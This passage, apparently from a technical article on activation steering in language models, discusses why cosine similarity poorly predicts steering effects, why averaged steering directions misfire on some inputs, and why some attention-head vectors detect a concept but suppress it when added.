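An experimenter has to remove the suspected feature and steer again, because comparing it with v by cosine is not enough. Raj steered towards one behaviour and measured another in 1,176 combinations of behaviours, layers and models. Vectors with a positive cosine tended to push each other's behaviours the same way, but the correlation was only 0.29. The absolute cosine was almost unrelated to the size of the effect.

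Steerability depends more on the dataset than on the details of the model. Across the 40 datasets, steerability in Llama had a rank correlation of 0.77 with steerability in Qwen, even though the models differ in size and training. Outliers and learned normalization weights differ from model to model, so they are unlikely to explain such similar rankings.

### Behaviours without a single direction

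A vector that is accurate on average can also be wrong for particular inputs. Suppose the shift that produces a behaviour is (1, 0) for two thirds of inputs and (−0.8, 0.6) for the rest. The average shift, (0.4, 0.2), has a projection of +0.4 on the first shift and −0.2 on the second. Steering with it would therefore move a third of the inputs the wrong way, even though its average effect is positive.

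The 2025 replication supports this explanation with two measurements. The first is the cosine between v and the activation difference within each training pair. In the six datasets that were easiest to steer, these differences pointed in similar directions, while in the six hardest they were scattered or even at right angles to v. The second is how well the positive and negative activations separate along v, relative to the spread within each set. Higher values on either measure predicted larger effects and fewer reversals. Braun argues from these results that a single direction is often too simple.

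Both measurements are correlations across datasets, and not every study finds one. For the 50 behaviours that Bas and Novak tested, the correlation between separation and the strength of the trait was −0.05. But they measured separation as the average difference between positive and negative examples, without dividing by the spread. They also scored how much of the trait the steered replies showed, not how far steering had changed it. Their result shows that a large difference does not make a vector effective, but it provides little evidence about which inputs steering pushes in the opposite direction.

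Several of Tan and colleagues' datasets had two clusters of questions with different slopes, sometimes one positive and one negative. An experimenter could compute a separate vector from each cluster's training questions and test it on new questions of the same kind. If the new vector works where the old one backfired, and both have the same length and angle to the stream, then the old vector's direction caused the failure, not fixed rescaling.

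### Vectors that detect a concept but suppress it

A steering vector can reliably detect a concept, meaning that texts with the concept have larger components along it, yet suppress that concept when added. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found such vectors in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, which steered individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. For each head, they computed a difference-of-means vector from its outputs and added it to those outputs instead of to the residual stream. With one vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen, a text with the concept had a larger component than one without it 97% of the time, yet wealth-seeking fell steadily as the steering strength went from negative to positive.

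All five concepts had such inverted vectors in all three models. In Gemma, 85 of the 529 heads that detected a concept well had a clearly inverted effect, and 95 had a clearly normal one. Inversion was rarer in the residual stream, where ordinary steering takes place. Only 4 of 91 layer outputs were clearly inverted, and none were strongly inverted, compared with 42 strongly inverted heads.

If the target behavior falls steadily as the steering coefficient rises from negative to positive, the push itself is reversed, so stretching the residual stream cannot be the explanation. Reversing the vector usually helps. In an existing method that steers many attention heads at once, Torop and colleagues reversed the vectors they had identified as inverted, and steering improved in 27 of 30 experiments.

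The inverted vectors were identified by measuring how later heads responded. A normal vector made the later heads' outputs more like those for texts with the concept, whereas an inverted one changed them as if the concept were absent. The sign of the average response classified 82% of the selected vectors correctly. The measurements came from the last token of the question, before the model had generated any text, so the reversal does not depend on the model's own reply.

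These results are consistent with overcorrection, and in self-repair, later components sometimes overcompensate for a removed head. But Torop and colleagues treat the later heads' response as a sign of inversion, not its cause. Another possibility is that the steered head itself detects a concept and writes something that opposes it. Adding the head's typical output for that concept would then strengthen the opposition. In that case, the reversal would come from strengthening a compensating mechanism already in the model, not from later components responding to the steering.

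Tracking the projection of the steering effect onto the added vector across layers could distinguish these explanations. Under overcorrection, the projection starts positive and turns negative in later layers. If the head is a counterweight, the projection can stay positive while the behaviour declines.

An experimenter could then hold the outputs of all later attention and MLP parts at their unsteered values and let only the final divisor change. If the target's lead now rises, the later components were causing the reversal. If it still falls, the experimenter would hold the divisor at its unsteered value too. If the lead then rises, that points to the gain as the cause, but if it still falls, the vector itself favours the wrong tokens.
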